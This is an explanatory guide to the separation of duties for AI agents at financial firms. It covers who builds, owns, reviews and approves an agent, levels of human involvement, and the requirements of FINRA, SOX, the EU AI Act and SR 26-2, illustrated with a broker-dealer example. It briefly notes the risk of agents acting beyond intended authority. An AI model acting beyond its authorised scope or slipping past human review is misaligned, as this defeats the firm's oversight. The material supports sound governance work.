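# Separating the makers, owners and reviewers of AI agents in financial firms

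## Who builds, owns and checks an AI agent

Separation of duties, also called segregation of duties, means splitting a task so that no one person can both carry it out and approve it. Financial firms have long used it. The clerk who prepares a payment does not release it, and the programmer who writes a change to the firm's software has someone else put it into use. AI agents make this separation harder to maintain because the tools for building them let a single employee, even one who is not a programmer, write, release and check an agent.

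### AI agents and low-code platforms

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out tasks, such as drafting replies or preparing payments, through other systems. The planning sets it apart from older office automation, in which a developer wrote out each step in advance. Ruppert, an executive at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates broker-dealers in the United States, describes agents in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* as systems that complete tasks "without human intervention", though he adds that their autonomy varies. Many agents stop and wait for a person. Ruppert also lists the types of agent that broker-dealers have begun to explore. The two most relevant here are conversational agents, which answer people in ordinary language while drawing on several of a firm's systems, and process automation agents, which run business workflows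 and make decisions within set limits.

Agents are already fairly common in finance. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported active adoption. That figure includes 29% who were still running pilots and 23% who had gone further.

A low-code platform, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, is software for assembling applications from ready-made parts with little or no programming. To build an agent on one, an employee types instructions in plain language, points the agent at some documents, and adds connectors, which are ready-made links to a mailbox, a customer database or a payments system. The employee then tests the agent and publishes it. Unless an administrator has set limits, one login may be enough for all of this, and the agent's drafts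 can then arrive in the same employee's queue for approval. In older software projects, work passed from a business analyst to a developer, then to a tester and an operations team, because few people had all the skills. Those handovers gave firms some separation of duties without anyone having to design it, and a low-code platform removes them.

The people who build AI agents have also changed. In a March 2025 consultation report, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) noted that all types of employees may be experimenting with AI tools, including those with no training in data or technology. Some firms warned IOSCO that banning the tools outright could push staff to use them on personal devices. This gives firms a reason to permit the tools and control their use.

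The example throughout is a 40-person broker-dealer, a business that trades securities for customers and on its own account. Its four-person operations team has an agent, built on a low-code platform, that drafts 400 replies to customers a day and prepares wire-transfer instructions, which are orders for the firm's bank to send a customer's money elsewhere. At the start, one operations analyst on the team has built the agent, switched it on and approved its output.

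### Maker, owner, reviewer and approver

The analyst has been filling four roles at once.

A **maker** is anyone who builds or changes an agent, regardless of job title. A colleague who later rewrites one line of the agent's instructions also becomes a maker.

The **owner** is the person accountable for the agent's purpose, use and continued operation. The owner needs the authority to limit what the agent does or switch it off, but does not need technical skill. Someone has to hold this role even after the maker has moved to another job.

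The **reviewer** checks an agent's design or its outputs and can reject them. If someone reads the drafts but cannot reject them, the firm should not count that person as a control.

The **approver** is the person who must consent before a release or an action goes ahead. One person often reviews and approves in a single step, so the two roles are easy to confuse, but a person can do one without the other. A manager who signs off on a release based on a colleague's test report has approved it without reviewing it. An employee who reads a sample of yesterday's replies is reviewing them but can't approve them, because they have already been sent.

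The agent itself should hold none of these roles. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published draft guidance on AI. The draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), suggested that firms adapt their human-resources controls to agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped that idea from the final text of 15 October, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, and now advises firms to recognise that agents do not reason as humans do and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

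An agent usually acts through a service account, a non-human login, so the record of a wire at the example firm might read "prepared by the agent, approved by the analyst". But the analyst wrote the instructions that the agent followed, so only one person was involved in the payment. Anyone assessing separation of duties therefore has to trace each login to the person who can change what it does.

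### The two purposes of separation

Firms separate duties for two reasons, the first of which is to make fraud harder. An employee who can prepare a wire transfer, release it and adjust the records afterwards can steal alone. If only a colleague can release the wire, the thief has to recruit that colleague, who may refuse, report the approach or want a share. Theft is still possible, but it requires collusion, which is harder to arrange and keep quiet.

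The second reason is that another person may notice an error the first one missed, such as a wrong account number or a reply that quotes last year's fees. This works only if the second person checks the draft carefully. At the example firm, one reviewer who worked through the 400 drafts for eight hours without a break would have 72 seconds for each, in which to read the customer's message, open the account record and compare both with the draft. A reviewer with other work to do will have much less time and, if the time gets short enough, will approve drafts without checking them.

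A control can work against theft but fail against honest mistakes, or the reverse. Suppose the approver checks only that the receiving account for each wire is in the customer's own name. A thief on the operations team gains little from a wire that can only reach the customer, so the check works fairly well against theft. But it lets through a wire for $50,000 when the customer asked for $5,000. Now suppose a careful colleague compares every wire with the customer's request, but the analyst can still edit the instruction after the colleague has signed. This catches most honest mistakes, but a dishonest analyst can change the account number after the signature.

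Another difference is that an approver can deter theft but not errors, which matters more for AI agents than it did for clerks. A thief who cannot tell which wires the approver will open risks being caught on any of them, so even a lazy approver deters some theft, at least until colleagues learn the approver's habits. The AI model makes mistakes at the same rate whether or not anyone reads its drafts. A firm that has gone years without a theft under a two-signature rule has therefore learned very little about whether the second signature catches mistakes.

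Regulators recognise this danger. IOSCO's 2025 report describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, and attributes it to a mix of the user's experience and confidence, the system's design and the firm's own policies. The FSB's June draft suggests that firms investigate when people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, which it calls rubber-stamping. Such a pattern gives a firm reason to find out whether anyone is checking the recommendations, though the agent may simply be good at the task.

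### Build review and output review

Checking an AI agent involves two separate jobs, build review and output review. In build review, the reviewer checks an agent, or a change to it, before release. This covers the agent's written instructions, the systems it can reach, its permissions in those systems, and its test results. In output review, the reviewer checks what a released agent writes or does, before or after the output takes effect.

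Each finds faults that the other tends to miss. At the example firm, a build reviewer might notice that the agent can read every customer's file when it needs only the file of the customer who wrote in. A reader of the drafts would probably miss this, because the drafts can look perfect even when the agent has far too much access. A build reviewer can also catch a fault in the instructions with less work than a reader of the drafts. If the analyst has typed the wrong wire fee into the instructions, every reply that mentions the fee will repeat the mistake until someone changes the line.

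Build review is not enough on its own, though, because nobody can fully predict what an agent will write. According to a law-firm bulletin on Mondaq that summarises IOSCO's work on AI, developers specify the rules that traditional software follows, but no one can specify or anticipate all of a generative AI system's behaviour before a firm puts it to use. An agent may answer a test question about a transfer correctly and then misread the same request when a real customer phrases it oddly. Only someone who reads that reply alongside the customer's message will find the mistake.

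Build review also continues after release. The actions and capabilities of agents can change over time, "especially if they gain access to new tools or receive new prompts", according to the FSB's final text, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). For example, the analyst could take two minutes to add a connector that lets an agent send emails it could previously only draft. The earlier review covered an agent that only drafted emails, so it would be of little use in judging one that sends them.

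A firm must therefore decide separately who may review the build and who may review the outputs, and the answers can differ. The maker is a poor choice to review the build, having already decided that the design is sound. For routine replies, the maker may be a good output reviewer because they know the agent's weak spots. The FSB's draft, however, has firms assign the monitoring of a released system to staff who took no part in its design or development, to promote objectivity. The maker should not approve wires, because separation there is meant to guard against fraud.

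### Four levels of human involvement

A person who reviews an agent's output can have a great deal of power over the agent or almost none. IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* of May 2026 divides this range into four levels, and the Mondaq bulletin gives the definitions. The table applies each level to a task at the example firm.

| Level | What the AI system may do | Example | If the person does nothing |
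|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act on its output; a person uses the output or ignores it | The agent drafts an answer to a complaint, and an employee rewrites it and sends it | The customer gets no answer |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts only if a person approves | The agent prepares a wire and submits it to the bank once the approver consents | The money stays where it is |
| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The agent queues a reply about statement dates, which goes out after 30 minutes unless an employee stops it | The reply goes out |
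| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts with no human involvement | The agent acknowledges each incoming form as soon as it arrives | The acknowledgement goes out |

The levels differ most in the last column. With a human in the loop, an absent approver causes delays that customers will soon complain about, whereas an absent reviewer on the loop causes no visible trouble, because replies continue to go out, including those with mistakes.

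The gap between the first two levels is narrower but still important for payments. An agent with a human in the loop can submit a wire, and only a software gate holds it back, so a faulty gate lets money out. With a human in control, the agent has no way to submit the wire. The FSB's draft lists this stricter arrangement as an option for firms, which can deny agents direct access to payment systems and leave execution to a person.

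The levels apply to individual actions, so one agent may work at several levels in the same morning. The phrase "the agent has a human in the loop" therefore means little in a policy unless the policy also names the actions that need approval. According to CNA, the FSB's final guidance similarly calls for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

Different bodies also define these labels differently. The FSB's draft uses "human-on-the-loop" for a person who steps in periodically or only where necessary. Its example is a chatbot that answers routine inquiries alone and alerts staff when it detects a frustrated customer. Under IOSCO's definitions, most of that chatbot's answers would count as out of the loop, because nobody has the chance to disapprove them before the customer receives them. A firm that borrows the terms should write down whose definitions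 it uses.

The four levels describe who has the power to stop an action, not how much attention that person pays. An approver with full power can still approve everything without checking it. In a passage that Mondaq quotes, IOSCO calls human oversight a widely accepted safeguard but warns that overseers may over-rely on the AI and may be unable to oversee some processes adequately.

### Two meanings of "supervision"

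The word "supervision" has two senses in this field, and official documents seldom stop to say which one they intend.

In the first sense, a firm supervises its own staff and business. FINRA Rule 3110 makes this a legal duty for broker-dealers. Registered principals, who are qualified under FINRA's rules to supervise a broker-dealer's business, carry it out. Ruppert means supervision by the firm when he writes that firms with robust "GenAI supervision" may be better placed to benefit from the technology.

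IOSCO's toolkit concerns supervision in the second sense, in which a public authority oversees firms. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), which reprints the press release, presents it as a practical aid for regulators, with a separate extract for on-site examinations. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the tools as non-binding and non-prescriptive. A compliance officer who reads "supervisors" in the toolkit as "our managers" will mistake questions an examiner might ask for duties the firm already has. The questions are still useful for anticipating what an examiner may want to know.

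FINRA, a private body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes the rule that requires firms to supervise themselves and examines how well they do it. If the analyst at the example firm approves a wire to the wrong account, the firm's own supervision has failed. FINRA's examiners may later ask why the firm let the person who built the agent approve its payments.

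## Binding rules on reviewing one's own work

No rule now in force at the example firm explicitly bars the maker of an AI agent from reviewing it. The firm has to infer whether this is allowed from rules about people who supervise themselves, most of which predate AI agents. Among the main US and EU rules, only FINRA Rule 3110 forbids self-review in general terms, and its ban applies to people with a supervisory function. The others require reasonable or effective controls, which a firm may find hard to achieve without a second person.

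| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it forbid self-review? |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US broker-dealers | Yes, for supervisors, with a narrow exception based on the firm's size or the supervisor's rank |
| FINRA Rule 2210 | US broker-dealers | Not expressly; a registered principal must approve some communications before use |
| FINRA Rule 3120 | US broker-dealers | Not expressly; a named principal must test the firm's procedures and report every year |
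| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404, with audit standard AS 2201 | US public companies and their auditors | No; controls over financial reporting must be effective |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Those who supply or use high-risk AI systems, including credit scoring | Not for credit scoring; one rule requires two people to confirm a biometric match |

### Rule 3110 and the ban on supervising oneself

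FINRA's *3110. Supervision* requires each broker-dealer to maintain a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's own rules. The firm must also establish, maintain and enforce written procedures that meet the same standard. These procedures set out each supervisor's title, registration status, location and responsibilities, and the firm must amend them promptly when its supervisory system changes. If the example firm's agent takes over drafting customer letters and a different person starts checking them, the firm must update its written procedures.

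The procedures must prohibit anyone who performs a supervisory function from supervising their own activities. They must also prohibit a supervisor from reporting to a person they supervise, or from having their pay or continued employment depend on that person. A firm therefore cannot avoid the ban on self-review by giving the job to a subordinate. If the head of operations builds an agent and appoints a deputy to supervise that work, the arrangement breaks the rule because the deputy's bonus depends on the head of operations.

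A firm may depart from either prohibition only if it determines that it cannot comply because of its size or the supervisor's position. It must then document the factors behind that determination and how the arrangement otherwise meets the general duty of reasonable supervision. FINRA expects such cases to arise generally where the firm is a single person, or where the supervisor is its most senior executive or one of several at that level. The ban does not lapse below a set headcount or because someone works alone in a branch. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-10* confirms that it still applies to one-person "offices of supervisory jurisdiction", which carry out key functions such as executing orders or holding customers' money.

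At a 40-person firm the exception might cover the chief executive, who has no superior to act as supervisor. If the chief executive built an agent, the firm might record this in the file and explain that the head of compliance reads a weekly sample of the agent's work and reports the results to the board. The head of compliance presumably reports to the chief executive, so the firm would need the exception for that reporting line as well. The operations analyst clearly does not qualify, since the firm has other people who could supervise the work.

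Similarly, an office inspector may not be assigned to the office under inspection or report to anyone who is. A firm with only one office can usually claim an exception, but it must explain in the inspection report why it could not comply and how the inspection was otherwise adequate.

### Whether an agent's output counts as its maker's activity

The ban concerns a supervisor's "own activities", and Rule 3110 deals throughout with the activities of people. If a registered principal builds the reply-drafting agent and then reviews its drafts, it is unclear whether that principal is supervising their own activities. FINRA does not appear to have settled the point, and no title on its *Notices* list as of 1 December 2026 concerns AI agents.

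The ban arguably applies because the principal wrote the instructions behind every draft. Rule 3110 also requires a firm's records to show the names of the persons who prepared outgoing correspondence, so the firm has to attribute each letter to a person rather than a service account. On the other hand, the principal did not compose the individual reply, and reading it may feel much like reading a junior colleague's draft. The argument for applying the ban seems stronger, especially when a fault in the drafts would reflect badly on the principal's design. A firm with a second principal available loses little by assuming the ban applies.

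Build review is easier to classify. Writing or changing an agent's instructions is plainly something the principal did, so someone else should supervise it.

Under Rule 3110, a registered principal must conduct the required reviews of correspondence. Assuming the analyst is not a registered principal, they could do this work only if a principal delegated it. The principal may delegate some of it to unregistered staff but remains responsible for it and must take reasonable steps to see that they do it properly. The firm could therefore ask a colleague of the analyst to read drafts. Asking the analyst is riskier, because a delegated review is arguably still a supervisory function, and the analyst would then be supervising their own agent. The rule does not stop the analyst from proofreading drafts before the supervisory review.

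The principal does not have to read all 400 replies before they go out, but the firm's procedures must provide for review that identifies and properly handles customer complaints, instructions, and matters involving funds or securities. The firm decides how much more review other correspondence needs, based on risk. If it lets some correspondence go unread, it must train staff in its procedures, document the training, and check that staff follow the procedures. The record of a required review must identify the reviewer, the correspondence reviewed, the date, and any action taken on a significant regulatory problem. "Merely opening a communication is not sufficient review", according to FINRA, so an approval queue that marks a draft as reviewed when someone clicks on it would not be enough.

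A different part of Rule 3110 covers wires. When money moves from a customer's account to a third party or an outside institution, the firm's procedures must include a documented way to confirm the transfer with the customer, notify them or follow up. The firm may use reasonable risk-based criteria to decide whether the instruction is authentic. The rule does not expressly require a second employee to sign each wire.

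At the example firm, the duty to contact the customer about such a transfer is therefore more specific than the duty to get a colleague's approval. But if the same agent prepares the wire and writes the confirmation, it may copy a wrong amount into both. If the analyst can also edit the confirmation, a dishonest one can hide a theft. So the firm may need a second person to make its supervision reasonable, even where no clause requires a second signature.

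### Rule 2210 and approval before use

Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a broker-dealer's duty to obtain approval for a written message depends largely on how many people receive it. A message to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days is correspondence, and a message to more than 25 is a retail communication. An appropriately qualified registered principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. Correspondence needs only the supervision and review that Rule 3110 requires. For messages that go only to institutional investors, the firm writes procedures for a principal's review and can choose to review some messages only after use.

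Several kinds of retail communication do not need approval before use. The most relevant exception covers messages that make no financial or investment recommendation and do not otherwise promote the firm's products or services. Posts on interactive online forums are also exempt, as is some market commentary that contains no recommendation. The firm must still supervise all of these as it supervises correspondence. A firm may also reuse, without prior approval, a piece that another broker-dealer has filed with FINRA, if the firm makes no material changes and FINRA's staff replied that the piece appeared to meet the standards.

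The agent drafts 400 replies a day, or 8,400 over 21 working days. Each reply goes to one customer and so looks like correspondence, but a stock paragraph that appears in one reply in 300 would reach 28 people if each reply went to a different retail customer. If the paragraph explains when account statements arrive, the exception for non-promotional messages covers it. If it recommends the firm's cash-management account, a principal may have to approve it before use.

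The definitions in Rule 2210 give no test for when similar passages in separate replies count as one communication, and an AI model may word the same sales pitch differently each time. The firm can avoid most of the problem by instructing the agent not to recommend or promote anything and checking that it complies. Alternatively, a principal could approve a fixed paragraph that the software inserts without rewording.

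The approval clause does not require the principal to be someone other than the author. Rule 3110 probably closes that gap, because it lists final approval of retail communications among the functions that make an office supervisory. A principal who approves an advertisement they wrote is therefore likely to be supervising their own activities.

FINRA has proposed to replace the approval requirement. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14*, issued on 9 July 2026, it acknowledged that firms find the requirement hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because the right standard depends on who receives a message and what it promotes. The speed and volume of AI-generated text make this harder. Some commenters had objected that the requirement is hard to reconcile with extensive use of AI to review communications.

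Under the proposal, each firm would write procedures to decide which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use, based on factors such as the product's complexity, the preparer's qualifications and experience, and whether the message contains a recommendation. For AI-generated messages, the firm could also consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. Firms that allowed some messages to be used without prior review would have to train staff and monitor compliance. Content standards would stay the same, so a misleading message would still breach the rule whether or not anyone had approved it.

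FINRA plans to file the proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the second quarter of 2027, according to its policy agenda of 12 October 2026. The SEC generally has up to 240 days after publishing a proposal to approve or reject it, so it may not decide until early 2028. Until a new rule takes effect, a principal must still approve the retail communications that the present rule covers. A separate amendment to Rule 2210, effective 1 February 2027, allows certain projections of performance but does not implement this proposal.

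### Rule 3120 and testing the supervisors

FINRA Rule 3120 requires a broker-dealer to test its supervision, since its written procedures may be poor or staff may not follow them. The firm must identify to FINRA one or more principals who run a system of supervisory controls. These principals must test and verify that the firm's procedures are reasonably designed, and add or amend procedures where the tests show a need. At least once a year, they must give senior management a report on the controls, the test results, any significant exceptions and the changes made in response.

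Suppose the example firm's procedures have a principal read one in ten of the agent's routine replies. The person responsible under Rule 3120 could check whether the principal read that share and whether it is enough to detect a recurring mistake, for example by planting known errors among the drafts. If reviewers missed most of the planted errors, the firm would have to consider changing its procedures, and the result, if significant, should be reported to senior management.

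Rule 3120 does not expressly require the tester to be independent of the person who wrote or operates the procedures. One principal could therefore write the procedures for reviewing the agent, carry out the reviews and test the procedures without breaching the letter of that rule. The arrangement might still breach Rule 3110, since testing one's own supervision closely resembles supervising one's own activities. In a 40-person firm, a principal from another department could do the testing.

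### What FINRA has told firms about AI agents

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) contains the regulator's fullest list of considerations for AI agents. It came out in December 2025, and FINRA appears to have published no 2027 edition by the start of December 2026. The report restates existing duties and adds many suggestions, introduced with phrases such as "may wish to consider", and a firm can easily confuse the two.

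| Subject | Existing duty under FINRA's rules | Suggestion or observed practice in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Maintain a reasonably designed system tailored to the business | Adopt supervisory processes specific to the type and scope of the agent |
| Human review | Have a principal review correspondence and approve certain retail communications | Decide where a person should be in the loop |
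| Records | Keep communications and identify who prepared and reviewed correspondence | Log prompts and outputs, and track model versions and the agent's actions |
| System access | No clause specific to agents in Rules 3110, 2210 or 3120 | Monitor the agent's access, and give human and non-human accounts only the permissions they need |

FINRA's suggestions for agents do not include separating the maker from the reviewer. FINRA lists agents acting without human approval or beyond the user's intended authority as risks, but lets firms decide which limits to set and where a person should intervene. For generative AI more broadly, it suggests a formal review and approval process involving both business and technology experts. That process would add a second person to the build review at the example firm, though the firm could adopt a different process if it were reasonable.

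FINRA's suggestions can become binding once a firm writes them into its supervisory procedures, because Rule 3110 requires the firm to enforce those procedures. If the example firm's procedures require a second person to approve every change to the agent, and the analyst makes changes alone, the firm has failed to follow them. An examiner might also treat the absence of any log or human check as evidence that the firm did not reasonably supervise a payment agent. It is better for a firm to commit to a review it can carry out than to copy FINRA's whole list into its manual.

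FINRA's later statements on agents do not change these duties. Ruppert's post describing the types of agent that firms are exploring has a disclaimer that it creates no new requirements and does not relieve firms of existing ones. Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks And Use Cases For Agentic AI* (2026), a law-firm commentary, dates the post to 27 January and reads it as confirming that firms remain responsible for what their agents do.

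Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, made the same point at a Bloomberg conference on 15 October. "The supervisory requirements and obligations of firms don't change because of AI," he said, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He added that firms should keep people in the loop where appropriate and have employees who are accountable for AI processes. His remarks don't change the rules, but they are consistent with FINRA's written position, under which the example firm cannot excuse a missed review because software wrote the letter.

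FINRA may issue more specific guidance. It held a roundtable on AI in September 2026, and its October agenda includes draft guidance on using AI tools under its rules, scheduled for the fourth quarter "and following". Wider changes to the supervision rules could begin in the first quarter of 2027. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* reports that the SEC, which also examines broker-dealers, will check whether firms' use of AI fits their existing supervisory frameworks.

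### Sarbanes-Oxley and controls over the accounts

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company's management to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger public companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls, but many smaller ones are exempt from this requirement. Section 404 does not specify how to divide roles or mention separation of duties.

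Separation of duties comes from the standards that managers and auditors apply. Many US companies assess their controls against a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of accounting and finance associations. Under that framework, management separates incompatible duties or, where this is impractical, chooses alternative controls. Auditors follow AS 2201, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates public companies' auditors.

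Under AS 2201, an auditor first identifies the accounts and disclosures that could contain a material misstatement, meaning one large or important enough to matter to investors. The auditor then identifies the controls that address that risk and tests their design and operation, including whether the people who perform them have the necessary authority and competence. Under the standard, if a smaller company has too few accounting staff to separate every duty, the auditor evaluates whether its alternative controls are effective.

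One person holding two roles is therefore not automatically a violation. The auditor considers what misstatement could result and whether another control would prevent or detect it in time. If there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement would not be prevented or detected in time, the company has a "material weakness", and management may not report that its controls are effective.

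The example firm falls outside section 404 if it is privately owned and does not file annual reports as a public issuer. The analyst can edit the agent, release wires and reconcile the firm's records with the bank's, and so could make a false payment and then conceal it. If a listed company bought the firm and the wires were large enough to affect the group's accounts, an auditor would probably find a deficiency. A finance employee with no access to the agent could take over the reconciliation, using statements obtained directly from the bank. That might be enough to keep the accounts accurate, but the employee would find a false payment only after the money had gone, so the firm would still have reason to require separate approval beforehand.

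AS 2201 also makes an assumption that fits AI agents poorly. It generally treats an automated control as less risky than a manual one if the company's general controls over its IT systems are effective. That makes sense for software that performs the same calculation every time, but an agent may respond differently to similar requests. If the analyst can rewrite the agent's instructions without review, the controls over changes to the system are weak as well. The customer replies matter much less under AS 2201 because most of them never affect the accounts.

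### The EU AI Act and credit scoring

Unlike the American rules, the EU AI Act regulates AI systems directly. It classes a system as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate an individual's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, unless it is used to detect financial fraud. The example firm's agent drafts replies and prepares wires, which does not put it in that class. An agent would be high-risk if the firm opened a Dublin office and used it to score individuals applying for loans.

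These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For credit scoring, they now apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 14 requires a provider, roughly the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, to design high-risk systems for human oversight. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A firm that builds a credit-scoring agent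 on a low-code platform for its own use would probably be both provider and deployer, and so have to meet both sets of duties.

Neither article bars the maker from overseeing a credit-scoring agent. Article 26 expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff when it implements the provider's oversight measures. The Dublin office could therefore assign its sole loan officer, who also built the agent, if that person is competent and has real power to overrule a score. A junior employee who can only forward the agent's refusals to applicants would not satisfy the requirement, even if that employee had no part in designing the agent. EU financial-services law also sets internal governance requirements for banks and other financial institutions, and these may call for more separation than the AI Act does.

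The two-person rule in Article 14 covers remote biometric identification, such as identifying a person's face in camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Some law-enforcement, migration, border-control and asylum uses are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The rule does not apply to credit scores, so it does not require a lender to obtain two signatures on a loan refusal. Even for biometric matches, it does not bar the system's maker from being one of the two people.

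## Guidance on independent review of models and agents

Bank supervisors issued guidance on who should check a bank's models long before anyone built AI agents. By "model" they mean a calculation that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The guidance describes good practice but creates no legal duty. It is not addressed to the example firm, which is a broker-dealer, although a bank that bought the firm might extend its own policies to it. The guidance is still useful to the firm because it explains more fully than Rule 3110 what makes a reviewer independent.

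### The 2011 guidance and its replacement

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the earlier guidance in April 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

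Both versions rely on effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. Under SR 26-2, reviewers need the right expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough standing in the organisation to bring about a change. SR 11-7 had a similar list: incentives, competence and influence. Suppose the agent's instructions at the example firm contain the wrong wire fee. A colleague of the analyst can challenge this effectively only if she understands the instructions well enough to find the mistake, has no reason to keep quiet about it, and can hold up the release until the analyst corrects it.

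The two versions of the guidance, SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, differ on who should validate a model, which means establishing whether it performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validation overlaps with build review but continues after release, when the validator compares the model's estimates with actual outcomes. SR 11-7 advised that validators should generally be people who had neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it was found valid. SR 26-2 has no such general rule. In it, the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on "the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure".

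| Question | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should validate a model? | Generally, people who did not build or use it and have no stake in the result | People with enough expertise, independence and standing |
| How much do reporting lines matter? | Separate lines can support independence, but banks should judge it by actions and outcomes | Rigour matters more than structure, though differing incentives between reporting lines can create conflicts |
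| What may developers do? | Some of the validation, if an independent party critically reviews it | Test the model, with the test evidence then open to critical analysis in validation |
| How often should banks review a model? | At least once a year | As often as its purpose, method and changes warrant |

The change is smaller than the sentence about organisational structure suggests. SR 11-7 already treated independence as a means of getting honest criticism and never claimed that a separate department guaranteed it. SR 26-2 still tells banks to attend to conflicts of interest and gives the incentives of development and validation groups as its example. The agencies mainly removed the presumption against developers validating their own models. Under SR 11-7, a bank that allowed this had to explain why it was acceptable, whereas under SR 26-2 a critic would have to show that the developer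 was not independent enough.

Under SR 26-2, validation generally comes before a model's first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use the model sooner if it tells those affected about the model's limits and adds controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Internal audit evaluates whether the bank manages its models rigorously and whether staff follow the policies, and it generally does not repeat the validation.

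### What SR 26-2 covers and what it leaves out

SR 26-2 does not set enforceable standards, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. According to a footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't fault a bank merely because its validators report to the head of model development, but can act on the unsafe practice if those validators approve a faulty lending model and the resulting losses threaten the bank's soundness.

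The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), lists the older documents it withdraws, including the OCC's handbook for examiners on model risk management. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

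The third footnote of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance as "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without the footnote, most agents that write letters would probably fall outside the guidance, because it defines a model as a complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates, and these agents produce text.

Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for tools that the guidance does not cover. The agencies thus let the bank decide how to review an agent, but they do not suggest that it can release one without review. Laws on lending, privacy and payments still apply, and the agencies can still act on unsafe practices.

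SR 26-2 still covers ordinary statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, and an agent may use one of these. For example, a bank's agent might answer loan enquiries by looking up an applicant's file, using a statistical model to estimate the probability of default, and writing a letter. The guidance covers the model but not the agent. A validator who checked only the model could find it accurate and still miss that the agent sometimes opened the wrong applicant's file.

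Banks can use much of the method even where the guidance does not apply. Its advice on bought-in products is especially relevant to low-code platforms, where the AI model usually comes from an outside supplier. The agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still consider it important to validate the product and monitor its results. A firm without that information cannot inspect how the AI model works, so it has to test how the finished agent behaves. At the example firm, the reviewer could give the agent 50 past customer messages with known correct answers and compare its drafts with those answers.

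In its April bulletin, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, with particular attention to banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The request would invite comments from banks and the public. It would not create any duty to review an agent, though its questions might show which controls the agencies were considering.

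### Whether independence comes from reporting lines or skill

SR 26-2 puts rigour ahead of organisational structure, which raises an old disagreement about reviewers. Some hold that a reviewer is independent only if someone other than the builder's manager decides the reviewer's pay and promotion. Others hold that a reviewer needs the skill to find faults and the standing to have them corrected, regardless of reporting lines.

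One reason for separate reporting lines is that reviewers have an incentive to approve an agent their own manager wants to launch. If the head of operations has promised the chief executive that the agent will go live on Friday, a reviewer on the operations team has a reason not to raise a doubt. This is true even if the head of operations says nothing, because the reviewer knows that the head of operations will write their next appraisal. Skill does not remove this pressure, and a highly skilled reviewer may even be better at finding a respectable reason to approve.

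Reporting lines are also easy for an outsider to check. An examiner can learn in a few minutes who sets a reviewer's bonus, but judging whether a review was rigorous may mean repeating much of it. If rigour is the only test, the firm will usually judge its own reviews, and a firm under pressure to cut costs may conclude that a cheaper review was rigorous enough. Separate reporting lines also help objections reach senior people. If the reviewer and the maker share a manager, that manager can overrule an objection without anyone else hearing it.

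The first argument for requiring skill and standing is that an unskilled reviewer can miss serious problems. The example firm's head of compliance works outside operations but may never have opened the low-code platform. She might confirm that the analyst had filled in every field of the release form, yet read the list of the agent's connectors without noticing that one gives it access to every customer's file. Another member of the operations team might spot this at once. A firm that insists on separate reporting lines could therefore make its review useless.

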